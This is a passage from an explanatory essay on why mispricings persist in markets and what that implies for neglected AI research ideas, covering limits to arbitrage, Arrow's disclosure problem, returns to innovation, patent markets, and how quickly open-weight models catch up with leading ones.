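- The number of people and the amount of money already devoted to the task, including unpublished work if the laboratories will disclose it.
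- The size of gain that counts as a jump, the deadline, and each side's probability.
- The full list of benchmarks, because a test that starts from exciting results will always find jumps.

It would also take a lot of benchmarks. Suppose Christiano's view gives each one a 10% chance of a jump within a year, and Yudkowsky's view gives it 20%. A single jump favors Yudkowsky by two to one, while a benchmark with no jump favors Christiano by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to one. If two out of 20 benchmarks jump, exactly as Christiano's view predicts, the combined evidence is

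(0.1/0.2)² × (0.9/0.8)¹⁸ ≈ 2.1,

which is about two to one in his favor. Twenty jumps out of 200 would favor him by about 1,500 to one, but only if the benchmarks were independent. If one new training method improved 50 of them at once, those 50 jumps would be closer to a single piece of evidence.

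## Why do visible mispricings survive?

Most disputes about market efficiency depend on what counts as a normal return, but in March 2000 investors could identify one mispricing by multiplication alone. 3Com, an American maker of networking equipment, owned Palm, which made popular handheld computers. On March 2, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its shareholders before the end of the year, at a rate of about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

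If that plan went ahead, a 3Com share had to be worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares, because the rest of 3Com couldn't be worth less than nothing. But *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) reports that Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which made 1.525 Palm shares worth $144.97, while a 3Com share closed at $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com was worth −$63.16 a share, or about −$22 billion in total, although it was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

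The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times wrote about this the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for about two months. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and rules that stop informed traders from correcting a mispricing they can see. In Palm's case, the main limit was on short selling.

### Why traders couldn't correct Palm's price

In theory, the trade was easy. A trader could buy 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, borrow 152.5 Palm shares and sell them for $14,497, and have $6,316 left over. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the trader would receive 152.5 of them, return them to the lender, and still own 100 shares in whatever remained of 3Com.

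Short sellers struggled to find Palm shares to borrow. 3Com couldn't lend its 95% because it hadn't registered those shares for public trading. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the rest had generally agreed not to lend any right after the sale, and small investors' shares rarely reach the lending market. By mid-March, short sellers had managed to borrow and sell 19% of the tradable shares. By mid-July the figure was 148%, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it again. The mispricing shrank as these extra shares reached the market.

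Traders could also bet against Palm with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price later. A suitable pair of options works like a short sale without any borrowing. But so many people wanted to make this bet that it had become expensive. Two weeks after the sale, the rest of 3Com was worth −$16.26 a share at Palm's market price, and +$1.56 at the price a trader could get for Palm through options. The profit had almost gone. (Lamont did find a few moments when it hadn't, and made some money, but he and Thaler suspect that a few million dollars of such trades would have closed the gap.)

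Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, deny that the prices were wrong. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them for a fee, at rates of roughly 25% to 50% a year, while 3Com couldn't lend the ones it held. If a Palm share costs $100 and will earn $28 in fees before the handover, a share locked inside 3Com is worth only $72. The handover was also uncertain, since 3Com's board could cancel it. On May 8, 3Com announced that it would hand over the shares in July, months early. Palm fell almost 10% the next day and 3Com rose more than 10%, which makes sense if Palm's owners had just lost several months of fees. (3Com also announced a $1 billion share buyback, which muddies the comparison.)

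The fees explain why the gap wasn't free money, but not why anyone paid $95 for Palm. Every share ends up with an owner who isn't lending it out. On the first day, such owners held about $2.5 billion of Palm and earned no fees on it. Cherkes and colleagues reply that such an owner may have doubted that the handover would happen. But by mid-March that owner could have used options to buy the same stake in Palm for 23% less, and the options didn't depend on the handover. Most likely, some people overpaid and hardly anyone could profit from their mistake.

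### When the gap can widen first

Unlike Palm's, most mispricings have no expected end date, so a trader can be right about an asset's value and still lose money because the price moves further from it. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models this risk. Noise traders' beliefs change unpredictably, which makes the price risky even when the underlying value isn't. That risk deters better-informed traders from betting heavily against them.

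*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two contracts to deliver the same German bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must first deposit 6,500 marks with the exchanges, and will make 5,000 marks when the prices meet. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before then, the exchange demands another 5,000 marks immediately. A trader who can't pay has to close the position and lose 5,000 marks, even though holding it until the prices met was certain to earn the original profit.

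An idea that works is less exposed to this risk than an underpriced share. A trader who needs to sell before the asset pays out depends on other people to raise the price, whereas a better training method improves a laboratory's models whatever rivals think of the method. Sentiment matters mainly while the idea is unfinished, because the laboratory still has to hire people and raise money, which can get harder if an unfashionable approach becomes even less fashionable halfway through the project.

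### When clients take their money back

The traders who understand a mispricing are usually managing someone else's money, and Shleifer and Vishny's model shows why that matters. Suppose there is one unit of an asset, which will certainly pay $100 in the third period. In the first period, pessimistic noise traders put only $70 into it. Arbitrageurs add all $20 of their clients' money, so the price is $90. In the second period, the noise traders grow more pessimistic and put in only $60.

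The clients don't understand the strategy. They see only that it has lost money, and for every 1% that the arbitrageurs lose, the money under their management shrinks by 1.2%. If *p* is the new price, then

*p* = 60 + 20 × [1 − 1.2 × (1 − *p*/90)],

which gives $76.36. Here is how that compares with two kinder assumptions about the clients:

| After the loss, the clients ... | Arbitrageurs' funds | Price |
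|---|---|---|
| make up what the arbitrageurs lost | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| leave in whatever remains | $17.14 | $77.14 |
| withdraw some of the remainder | $16.36 | $76.36 |

In the last row, the arbitrageurs' share of the asset falls from 22.2% to 21.4%. They sell just when holding the asset would earn 31% by the next period, compared with 11% if they had bought at $90. In this example, withdrawals lower the price by only 78 cents. Most of the extra fall happens because nobody replaces the money the arbitrageurs lost.

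Fear of such losses makes arbitrageurs cautious from the start. In this example, they hold back cash if they think the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. If they think it is 50%, they invest only $17.43 in the first period, and the price is $87.43 instead of $90.

Long-Term Capital Management is the best-known example of a hedge fund hurt by widening gaps. Its partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. The fund bet that gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close, using more than $20 of borrowed money for every dollar of its own. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, the gaps widened instead, and the fund lost most of its capital in about two months. That September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion. Borrowing hurt the fund more than client withdrawals did. Shleifer and Vishny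 had written in 1997 that lenders may matter as much as clients, or more, because they usually demand repayment as soon as a fund's collateral falls too far.

Hombert and Thesmar, in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, model arbitrageurs who choose their financing in advance. Some of them keep their funding even when clients know very little, and their returns should recover more strongly after a bad spell. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987), in *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, suggest that an asset may even gain value when people can no longer trade it freely, as when a company goes private.

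Research funders face much the same problem. After three years without results, a funder can't easily tell whether the idea is bad, the team is bad or the work is slow. But the asset in the model is certain to pay $100, so a lower price makes it a better buy. A research idea has no guaranteed payoff, so three years without results is a real reason to think less of it, and funders who leave are often right to do so.

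A project that has shown no results is sometimes still worth funding. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, a 40% chance of showing results within three years. After three years without results, the chance that it works has dropped to 37.5%. The money already spent shouldn't affect the decision. If another three years at $1 million a year would establish whether the idea works, continuing makes sense whenever success is worth more than $8 million. A funder who judges only by recent results would stop. A grant that the funder can't cancel would protect this project, but it would equally protect slow projects that will never work.

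### When nobody can bet against it

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that a share's price reflects the views of its most optimistic potential buyers, not of everyone who has looked at it (summarized in Bart and Masse, 1981, *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*). Suppose 100 investors each value a share differently, at $51, $52 and so on up to $150, and each can buy one. If only 20 shares exist and nobody can sell short, the 20 most optimistic investors buy them at about $131. The other 80 think that price is too high, but they can only stay away. If each of these skeptics could sell one share short, the price would fall to about $90.

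The evidence for Miller's argument is mixed. Lamont and Thaler cite research in which shares that are expensive to short have high prices and poor later returns, as it predicts. But Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found that the shares analysts disagreed about most went on to earn higher returns, the opposite of another of its predictions. Sensible buyers can also bid less to allow for the missing skeptics, so Miller's effect needs some buyers who don't, and Palm seems to have had plenty of them.

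Yudkowsky's examples of inexploitable markets work the same way. He imagines a town, Boomville, with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who think house prices only go up, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect them to fall. The fools bid against each other until half of them give up. The managers can't short individual houses, so their opinion has almost no effect on the price.

His other example is Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup that raised $41 million, including $20 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Commenters on the forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and its team went to Apple for $7 million. The commenters couldn't make money from being right, because nobody could sell the startup's shares short.

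Neither example explains how an asset could stay underpriced. If a house in Boomville were selling for far less than it would soon be worth, any one of the hedge fund managers could correct the price by buying it. Yudkowsky concludes that a frothy housing market may contain many overpriced houses but few underpriced ones, so careless buyers can easily lose money there and even clever buyers will find it hard to make any.

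Skeptics can't sell a fashionable research approach short, just as they can't short an overpriced house during a housing boom. Shorting a big technology company's shares is a poor substitute, because the company does many other things. An approach that 95 out of 100 funders consider hopeless can therefore continue with money from the other five.

When a few enthusiasts are enough to keep an idea alive, bad ideas survive, but strange good ideas also get a chance. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because an experiment that most people expect to fail still produces information, and the enthusiasts are occasionally right. The buyer of an overpriced share, by contrast, gets nothing for the extra money.

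### When everyone waits for everyone else

In the explanations so far, the traders who recognize a mispricing have lacked either the shares or the money to correct it. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a bubble that lasts even though these traders together have enough of both. The price starts to rise above the asset's value at a time nobody knows exactly, and traders notice one after another. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold. No single trader can burst it, and none of them knows whether they noticed early or late.

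Suppose a share's price is rising 2% a month faster than savings would grow, and a crash would cut it by 40%. Holding the share for another month is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 5%. A trader who knows the price is far too high may keep the share, and if most traders do the same, the bubble keeps growing even after they all know about it. News that contains little information can then end the bubble by prompting everyone to sell at the same time. This may be one reason large market moves often have no obvious cause.

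It is hard to time a bet against a mispricing. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, held internet shares in early 2000 even though he thought technology shares were overvalued. He said afterwards, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned that April. The Tiger fund's manager refused to buy technology shares at all, and the fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up with those of funds that bought them.

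A researcher may stay with an overrated approach for similar reasons. For now, the jobs and publications are there, and a researcher who leaves early gives them up.

Waiting can also keep a good idea unused. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) describes a related model in which traders pay a cost for as long as they hold a position, so acting before the others do is expensive. A new type of computer chip can have the same problem. Programmers won't write software for it until enough people own one, and few people will buy one until there is software. Everybody might agree that the design is better and still wait. A company large enough to build the chip and write the software itself doesn't have to wait. Nor does a laboratory with an improvement it can use alone, such as a better training method.

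### Overfunded ideas and unused ones

The lack of short selling explains why bad ideas keep their funding, but not why good ideas go unused. Backing an idea is like buying a share, which people can do even when they can't sell short. Good ideas may go unused for other reasons, for example because funders are impatient, few can afford the cost, or the payoff depends on other people acting too.

A mispricing can also survive when nobody can bet enough on it to make the effort worthwhile. During the 2016 US presidential election, the prediction market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger market Betfair gave her 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheaper PredictIt contracts. PredictIt charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and it limited each bet to $850. After taxes, his expected gain was about $30, so he didn't bet.

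A discontinuity in AI progress needs an *undervalued* idea, so hype, which people often cite as proof that the field is irrational, can contribute to one only indirectly. When funders give up on a worthless approach that has cost them $1 billion, the waste stops, but AI doesn't suddenly get better. Hype can, however, draw away researchers and computers that a better idea needed. It raises the cost of hiring and computing for everyone else, so a neglected idea has to look more promising before anyone will back it.

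A good idea may need only one backer, but that backer needs both money and somebody able to do the work. Yudkowsky describes a simplified academia in which researchers want citations and funders want prestige. A project that would save many lives but earn little of either doesn't get done. It needs both a funder and a qualified researcher, so adding one altruist to either group doesn't help if nobody in the other is interested.

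An idea's chance of finding a backer also depends on how many funders could afford it. Suppose each potential funder has a 5% chance of being patient and well-informed enough to support a good idea. If 50 funders could pay for it and they decide independently, the chance that all of them turn it down is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the idea needs a training run that only five companies can afford, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If those five companies copy one another's judgment, the chance is closer to 95%.

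## What changes when ideas have no price and are hard to sell?

When funders copy one another, they often have little other information to use. Investors can look up a company's share price to see what other people think of it, but an untested way of training AI has no market price.

Suppose 100 analysts each estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by $20. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by only $2. A share price works a little like that average, at least when pessimists can sell short. Anyone can look up the price for free, and newcomers can use it to judge whether there is anything left to gain. Someone who thinks the share is worth $110 should buy at $100 but not at $109.89.

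A researcher with a promising idea has no price to check. If the idea is unpublished, it may be new, or ten laboratories may have tried it, failed and not reported the result. One participant in the EfficientZero dispute had a friend at DeepMind to ask. Without such a contact, another laboratory may well spend a further $1 million repeating the failed experiment.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) argues that prices can't guide research as they guide ordinary production. A baker needs to know that flour has become expensive, but not why. A researcher choosing the next experiment should know how everyone else's experiments turned out, and competing companies don't share those results freely. Arrow also thought a field should start with a wide variety of projects, because nobody has good grounds for choosing between them early on, and then drop the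 weaker ones as results come in. This works badly when each company sees only its own results.

### What researchers look at instead

Researchers and their funders do have some signals, and each is useful for something.

| Signal | What people can learn from it | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | How many later papers used or discussed an idea | What the idea is worth, or whether it has any more to give |
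| Salaries | What an employer expects a researcher to contribute | Which of the researcher's ideas, if any, the employer is paying for |
| Funding rounds | What the keenest investors think a whole company is worth | What the skeptics think, or what any single idea is worth |
| Benchmark scores | How well a system does a task today | How much further the method could go, and at what cost |

*Contracting for technological information* notes that people often measure technical advance by counting papers, patents and citations. Even a perfect count would need to be weighted by how much each advance matters. For ordinary goods, prices provide those weights, so a ton of gold counts as more output than a ton of gravel.

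These signals can also have the opposite effect from a price. A high share price deters the next buyer because it leaves less to gain, whereas high citation counts and big funding rounds tend to attract the next researcher, even if the easiest gains have already gone. High salaries make it expensive for a company to enter a fashionable area, but a student choosing a thesis topic will see them as a reason to join.

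An untried idea has no citations, funding round or score, and the same is true of an idea that somebody tried and abandoned without telling anyone.

### Why is an idea hard to sell?

Suppose a researcher working alone finds a few lines of code that cut the cost of training a large model by 20%. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $200 million a year, so $50 million for the code looks like a bargain. But the laboratory wants to see the code first, because it can't otherwise tell what the code is worth, and once it has seen the code, it can use it without paying. This difficulty applies to buying and selling information in general and is known as Arrow's disclosure problem.

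The laboratory could buy the code unseen. Arrow expected some buyers to base what they paid on the average value of similar information in the past. If one such offer in 100 is genuine, the average offer is worth $2 million. But once people learned that a laboratory had paid $2 million for code it hadn't seen, it would receive thousands of worthless offers, so it is safer to pay nothing.

A sale creates a further problem, because the first buyer can pass the idea on to other laboratories at almost no cost. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the only way to keep control of information is to use it yourself. This is difficult for someone who has an idea about AI but doesn't own a data center.

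The researcher can get around this by training a small model with the new method and letting the laboratory test it, which demonstrates the result without revealing the code. But the laboratory still has to believe that what works on a small model will work on a huge one. A company with enough money can also keep the method to itself and sell what it produces, as AI laboratories do when they charge customers for a model's answers.

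Stock traders can profit from information without revealing it. An analyst who works out that a $100 share is worth $110 can buy it without explaining why, and the purchase itself moves the price. A researcher can also use an idea in private, but this doesn't move a price because ideas don't have one.

### How much of an idea's value do discoverers keep?

Economists call ideas non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Once somebody picks up a $20 bill, nobody else can, but a thousand companies can use the same training method at once.

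Once an idea exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by finding it. Patents are an incomplete compromise between free use and reward. Arrow imagines an inventor who discovers that some metal resists high heat. The inventor might be able to charge the people who use that metal, but hardly anyone would pay for the idea of testing similar metals. Arrow expected basic research to suffer most, because its main use is in other people's research.

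Arrow also found a bias against major inventions, which arises even if the inventor can charge everyone who uses the idea. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product for $10 and sells it at cost. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy (16 − *p*) million units over the life of the invention. The inventor sets the royalty that earns the most.

| | Invention cuts the cost to $8 | Invention cuts the cost to $2 |
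|---|---|---|
| Best royalty per unit | $2 | $7 |
| Price to customers | $10 | $9 |
| Inventor's income | $12 million | $49 million |
| Total gain to inventor and customers | $12 million | $55.5 million |
| Total gain if anyone could use it for free | $14 million | $80 million |

The inventor of the small improvement captures all the value it actually adds, but the inventor of the large one shares that value with buyers because the most profitable price is below the old price. If the large invention costs $52 million to develop, nobody will develop it for profit, although its total value to the inventor and buyers would exceed that cost even with the royalty.

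A company that already has a monopoly has less reason to invent than an outsider. In this example, a monopolist would earn $9 million before the large invention and $49 million after it, so it would gain only $40 million. This is less of a concern for AI laboratories because they have several strong rivals, but it could matter if one got far ahead.

In practice, innovators seem to keep much less than in Arrow's example. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that they kept about 2.2% of the value that innovation created in the US between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with changes in profits and prices. When firms found cheaper ways to make things, most of the savings went to customers through lower prices. The estimates imply that innovators got about 7% of the gain at first, and that their profits then shrank by about 20% a year while society went on benefiting.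 If money loses 9% of its present value for each year of waiting, the innovator's share of the total is roughly

0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction, and added estimates for major industries.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measures how research at one US firm affects others. Firms that use similar technology can learn from that research, while firms that sell similar products may lose customers. The paper separates the two effects by comparing firms by the technical fields of their patents and by the industries they sell in. For example, a chipmaker and a maker of medical scanners might share technology but no customers.

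Firms in a thriving field might all do more research and all grow without learning anything from one another. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at changes in state and federal tax breaks, which encourage research whether or not a field is thriving. They found that firms gained far more by learning from each other's research than they lost when rivals' research drew customers away, and that society's return on research was at least twice the firm's own.

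Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with more firms and with data up to 2015. They estimated that additional research returns 14% to the firm that pays for it and 58% to society, a ratio of about four. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review based on 32 papers, also reports that social returns are much higher than private ones.

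A firm that gets 14% out of 58% keeps about a quarter, which is far more than 2.2%. Nordhaus's 2.2% is profits as a share of all the gains from rising productivity, including gains from ideas that nobody tried to sell. The quarter comes from Lucking and colleagues, who looked at what firms earn by spending a little more on research. That is closer to the choice a laboratory faces, but neither figure is an estimate for AI.

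Lost customers could matter a lot in AI. If a laboratory improves its chatbot slightly and wins a million users from a rival, it may profit greatly from an improvement that users barely notice. Lucking and colleagues point out that if firms took more from their rivals in this way than they learned from each other's research, they would do too much research. The effect isn't that large on average, but competing laboratories could easily put too much effort into one kind of research and too little into another.

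Because innovators keep little of the value their ideas create, there is good reason to expect that companies have left useful ideas untested, but less reason to expect that they have left enormously valuable ones. An innovator who keeps 2.2% of the value of a $1 trillion idea still gets $22 billion, which would pay for many failed experiments. Companies are more likely to pass over ideas of moderate value and basic research that mainly benefits other people's work.

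### Ideas that people do sell

In 1849 the American mechanic Walter Hunt patented the safety pin. He sold the patent for about $10,000 in today's money, and the buyer made millions. *Buy, Keep or Sell* (Akcigit, Celik and Greenwood, 2015) introduces its study of the American patent market with Hunt's story. Firms sold other firms 16% of the patents registered in the US between 1976 and 2006. This figure excludes licensing and patents that changed hands when one company bought another, so the full trade in ideas is larger.

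Patent sales mostly move ideas to companies that can use them better. Akcigit and colleagues measured how far each patent was from its owner's main line of technology. Firms were more likely to sell distant patents, and the buyers' own technology was usually closer to the patents they bought.

But the patent market is slow. The average sale came 5.48 years after the patent. Each patent is unique, likely buyers often keep their plans secret, and a buyer may wonder why the seller isn't using the idea if it's so good. Online marketplaces haven't solved this, because buyers and sellers prefer to meet in person. Traditionally, they have relied on agents who understood both the technology and the law, such as Edward Van Winkle, an early 20th-century mechanical engineer with a law degree.

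Akcigit and colleagues also built a model of the US economy to estimate how much the patent market affects growth. In the model, the economy grows by 2.08% a year with the patent market as it is, by 2.02% without one, and by 3.05% if every seller finds the perfect buyer at once. On these figures, the real market produces only about 6% of the extra growth that an ideal one would.

A patent gets around the disclosure problem by letting the inventor publish the idea and still charge for it. This works less well for a training method than for a safety pin, which anybody can buy and inspect, because the inventor can't see what a rival is running in its data center.

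AI laboratories can also buy ideas by hiring the people who have them. They then only have to value a person's record, not each idea. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI. Google got a license to the startup's technology and brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google to start the company. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

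Nobody outside these companies can tell how much of that money was for ideas, how much for skill and how much to keep someone away from a rival. But if laboratories will pay that much for one person, they evidently don't think every good researcher knows the same things. That fits the view that a particular researcher could beat the field.

### Profiting without selling the idea

Hirshleifer suggested that Eli Whitney could have speculated on cotton, which would have avoided the disclosure problem because a speculator doesn't need a buyer for the idea. In Hirshleifer's corn example, the person with the secret forecast of good weather gained 133 units of next year's corn. A bolder person would sell everything for 200 units of today's corn and buy 667 good-weather claims at 0.3 each. When the forecast became public, the claims would rise to 0.5 each, or 333 units of today's corn in total.

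The bolder person has a strong incentive to announce the forecast as soon as the claims are bought. Someone trying to sell the forecast would have to keep it secret until a customer paid, and would also have to prove it was genuine, since anyone could claim to know next year's weather.

In AI, the difficulty is knowing what to buy. If a laboratory learned how to train models with half the computing power, chipmakers' sales might fall, but they might also rise if customers responded by training more than twice as many models. Small inventions can also have large effects on prices. Hirshleifer mentions that a minor change in locomotives could lead planners to choose a different route for a new railroad, which would make some landowners rich and ruin others.

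Hirshleifer also showed that betting can pay for tests that nobody would otherwise run. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Each owner is convinced that their horse is the fastest and expects to win $90 by betting on it. None of them would pay for the race alone, but two or three would share the cost. Hirshleifer meant this as an example of waste. The same motive would be useful for testing a research idea worth far more than $5, but researchers who disagree about an idea usually can't bet on it.

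### Do the ingredients get more expensive first?

Business strategy scholars have had a similar debate. In *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986), Jay Barney argued that a company earns no unusual profit from a clever plan if it has to buy the resources for that plan in a perfect market. If everybody can see that a piece of land is ideal for a port, the landowner will charge accordingly, and the port company will earn an ordinary return even if it ends up with a monopoly.

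Barney's main exception is a company that judges a resource's future value better than others do. It might gain that advantage by studying its own unusual skills, but not by studying the industry, because its rivals can do that too.

Denrell, Fang and Winter (2003), in *The economics of strategic opportunity*, were more optimistic. In their view, an opportunity exists whenever a resource's price doesn't reflect its best use. This can easily happen, because when nobody has tried that use, people have to work out its value without a price to guide them. They think finding such an opportunity often depends on luck and on already owning something unusual that complements the resource.

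*Strategic factor markets*, a later paper on bargaining, adds that a buyer can profit even when everyone has the same expectations. Suppose a researcher would be worth $30 million to the one laboratory with the right data and $10 million to every other. That laboratory can hire the researcher for slightly more than $10 million and gain almost $20 million, even though everyone knows all the figures.

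Barney's argument applies well to AI plans that everyone shares. If every laboratory expects bigger models to pay off, chipmakers and researchers can raise their prices and take much of the profit. But sellers can't charge extra for a use that hasn't occurred to them. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence might need only a single gaming graphics card, the card's price doesn't reflect that. Neglected ideas are the most likely to cause a discontinuity, so Denrell and colleagues have the better argument in the case that matters most here.

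### Which claims about AI need prices?

An efficient stock market implies only that a vaccine company's share price reflects the company's chance of success, and the vaccine may still be ten years away. Farmer and Lo show that applying the hypothesis to the research, which has no such price, leads to the absurd conclusion that an AIDS vaccine is impossible because someone would already have developed it.

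Farmer and Lo would widen the definition of efficiency so that people with a real advantage can earn consistent profits in an efficient market. Under that definition, billions of dollars from a vaccine would be a fair reward for skill and effort, as would a talented investor's profits. They think finance and biotechnology differ only in degree. Arrow's disclosure problem suggests a bigger difference, since an investor can act on an insight by trading, while a scientist may have to persuade somebody to fund it. The wider definition also makes efficiency a poor argument against jumps in progress, because a skilled team could earn its fair reward by producing one.

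Some claims about AI depend only on competition. Once a method is public and plainly works, laboratories adopt it because it improves their products, and nobody has to put a price on the method. Christiano's argument that somebody will build a slightly worse AI first relies on people paying for AI systems, which have prices, so it doesn't require a market for ideas either. If a half-useful system can earn money, investors will find out from its sales.

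There is less reason to defer to the field's collective judgment when ideas have no price. It makes sense to defer to a share price because thousands of people have bet money on their opinions. No comparable bets have been made on a neglected approach to AI, so someone who disagrees with the field about it may only be disagreeing with a few busy people who considered it briefly. The dissenter could still be wrong, and would take longer to find out without a price to check against.

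"Someone would have found it already" is a good argument only if somebody has probably looked. Suppose an idea seems to have a 10% chance of working, and everyone would hear about a success. If there is a 50% chance that somebody has properly tested it, hearing nothing lowers the chance that it works to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. With a 90% chance that somebody has tested it, the figure falls to about 1%, and with a 5% chance, it falls only to about 9.5%.

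Thousands of researchers may work on transformers without any of them having tested some odd alternative, so the number of people in the field doesn't settle which of these cases applies. The calculation also depends on everyone noticing a success, but laboratories often have good reasons to hide theirs.

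## Can rivals see the gains they are supposed to compete away?

When a laboratory starts using a better training method, no price moves, so its rivals have to look for other signs of it. They can read the papers it chooses to publish, look up its benchmark scores and pay to use its released models. If it publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), they can download and examine the model, but they still don't get the whole method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Rivals mostly can't see training methods, failed experiments or unreleased models.

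Benchmark scores can mislead because developers can prepare for tests whose questions they know. The Chinese company Z.ai rated its open-weight model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing center CAISI, put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private programming test. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, while on a well-known public test they scored 75% and 87%.

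### How fast do secrets leak?

Industrial secrets didn't last long even before the internet. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Knowledge takes longer to show up in a rival's own work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how ideas spread between US firms, and found typical delays of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

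In AI, people usually measure how long others take to match a leading model's scores. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it finds the last date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counts the time since then as the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does a similar calculation with a different index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) examines the same ability using Epoch AI's data.

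| Source | What it compared with the leading models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
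| AISI | GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Some of the spread comes from timing. A model's lag grows by a day every day after its release, so Kimi's went from 64 days to 93 in a month. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

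It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open-weight developers matched the first leading model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. But Epoch AI put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. Both can be right, because the first measures how long it takes to match one landmark model, while the second also counts the time after the leaders have released better ones. Three eras chosen afterwards are also weak evidence of a trend.

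None of these figures measures how long a *method* stays secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists several ways for a rival to catch up. Researchers gossip, change jobs, or work out a method from public hints. A rival can also train on the leading model's answers, which transfers some of its ability without revealing how the leader produced it. Even a rival who learned everything on release day would still need perhaps three months for a training run. If the total lag is about four months, secrecy may account for only a small part of it.

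Measuring a rival's lag from the leader's release date leaves out the time between the end of training and release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A rival who finished training an equally capable model four months after that release would have been about eleven months behind OpenAI.

### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are a good case to follow because their first release has a definite date. These models write out long working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The main dates come from Cloutier and colleagues, Raschka and Epoch AI:

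- By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to work on an answer. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding steps of reasoning, and had hired Noam Brown, which also pointed in this direction.
- September 12, 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview.
- December 20, 2024: OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model that it didn't release until April 16, 2025.
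- January 20, 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days after o1-preview.
- February 24, 2025: Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason this way.
- May 28, 2025: DeepSeek released an improved R1.

On Raschka's index, the first R1 matched o1-preview, so catching up took a little over four months. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 started 12.1 points behind and only the May version closed the gap, so catching up took eight and a half months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation that o1 did, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

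Other laboratories were already working on similar ideas, so DeepSeek may have been partway there in September, and its quick replication doesn't show that OpenAI's secret leaked in four months. If DeepSeek did have a head start, the replication is stronger evidence that many laboratories were pursuing similar ideas, which fits Christiano's picture, than that secrets leak easily.

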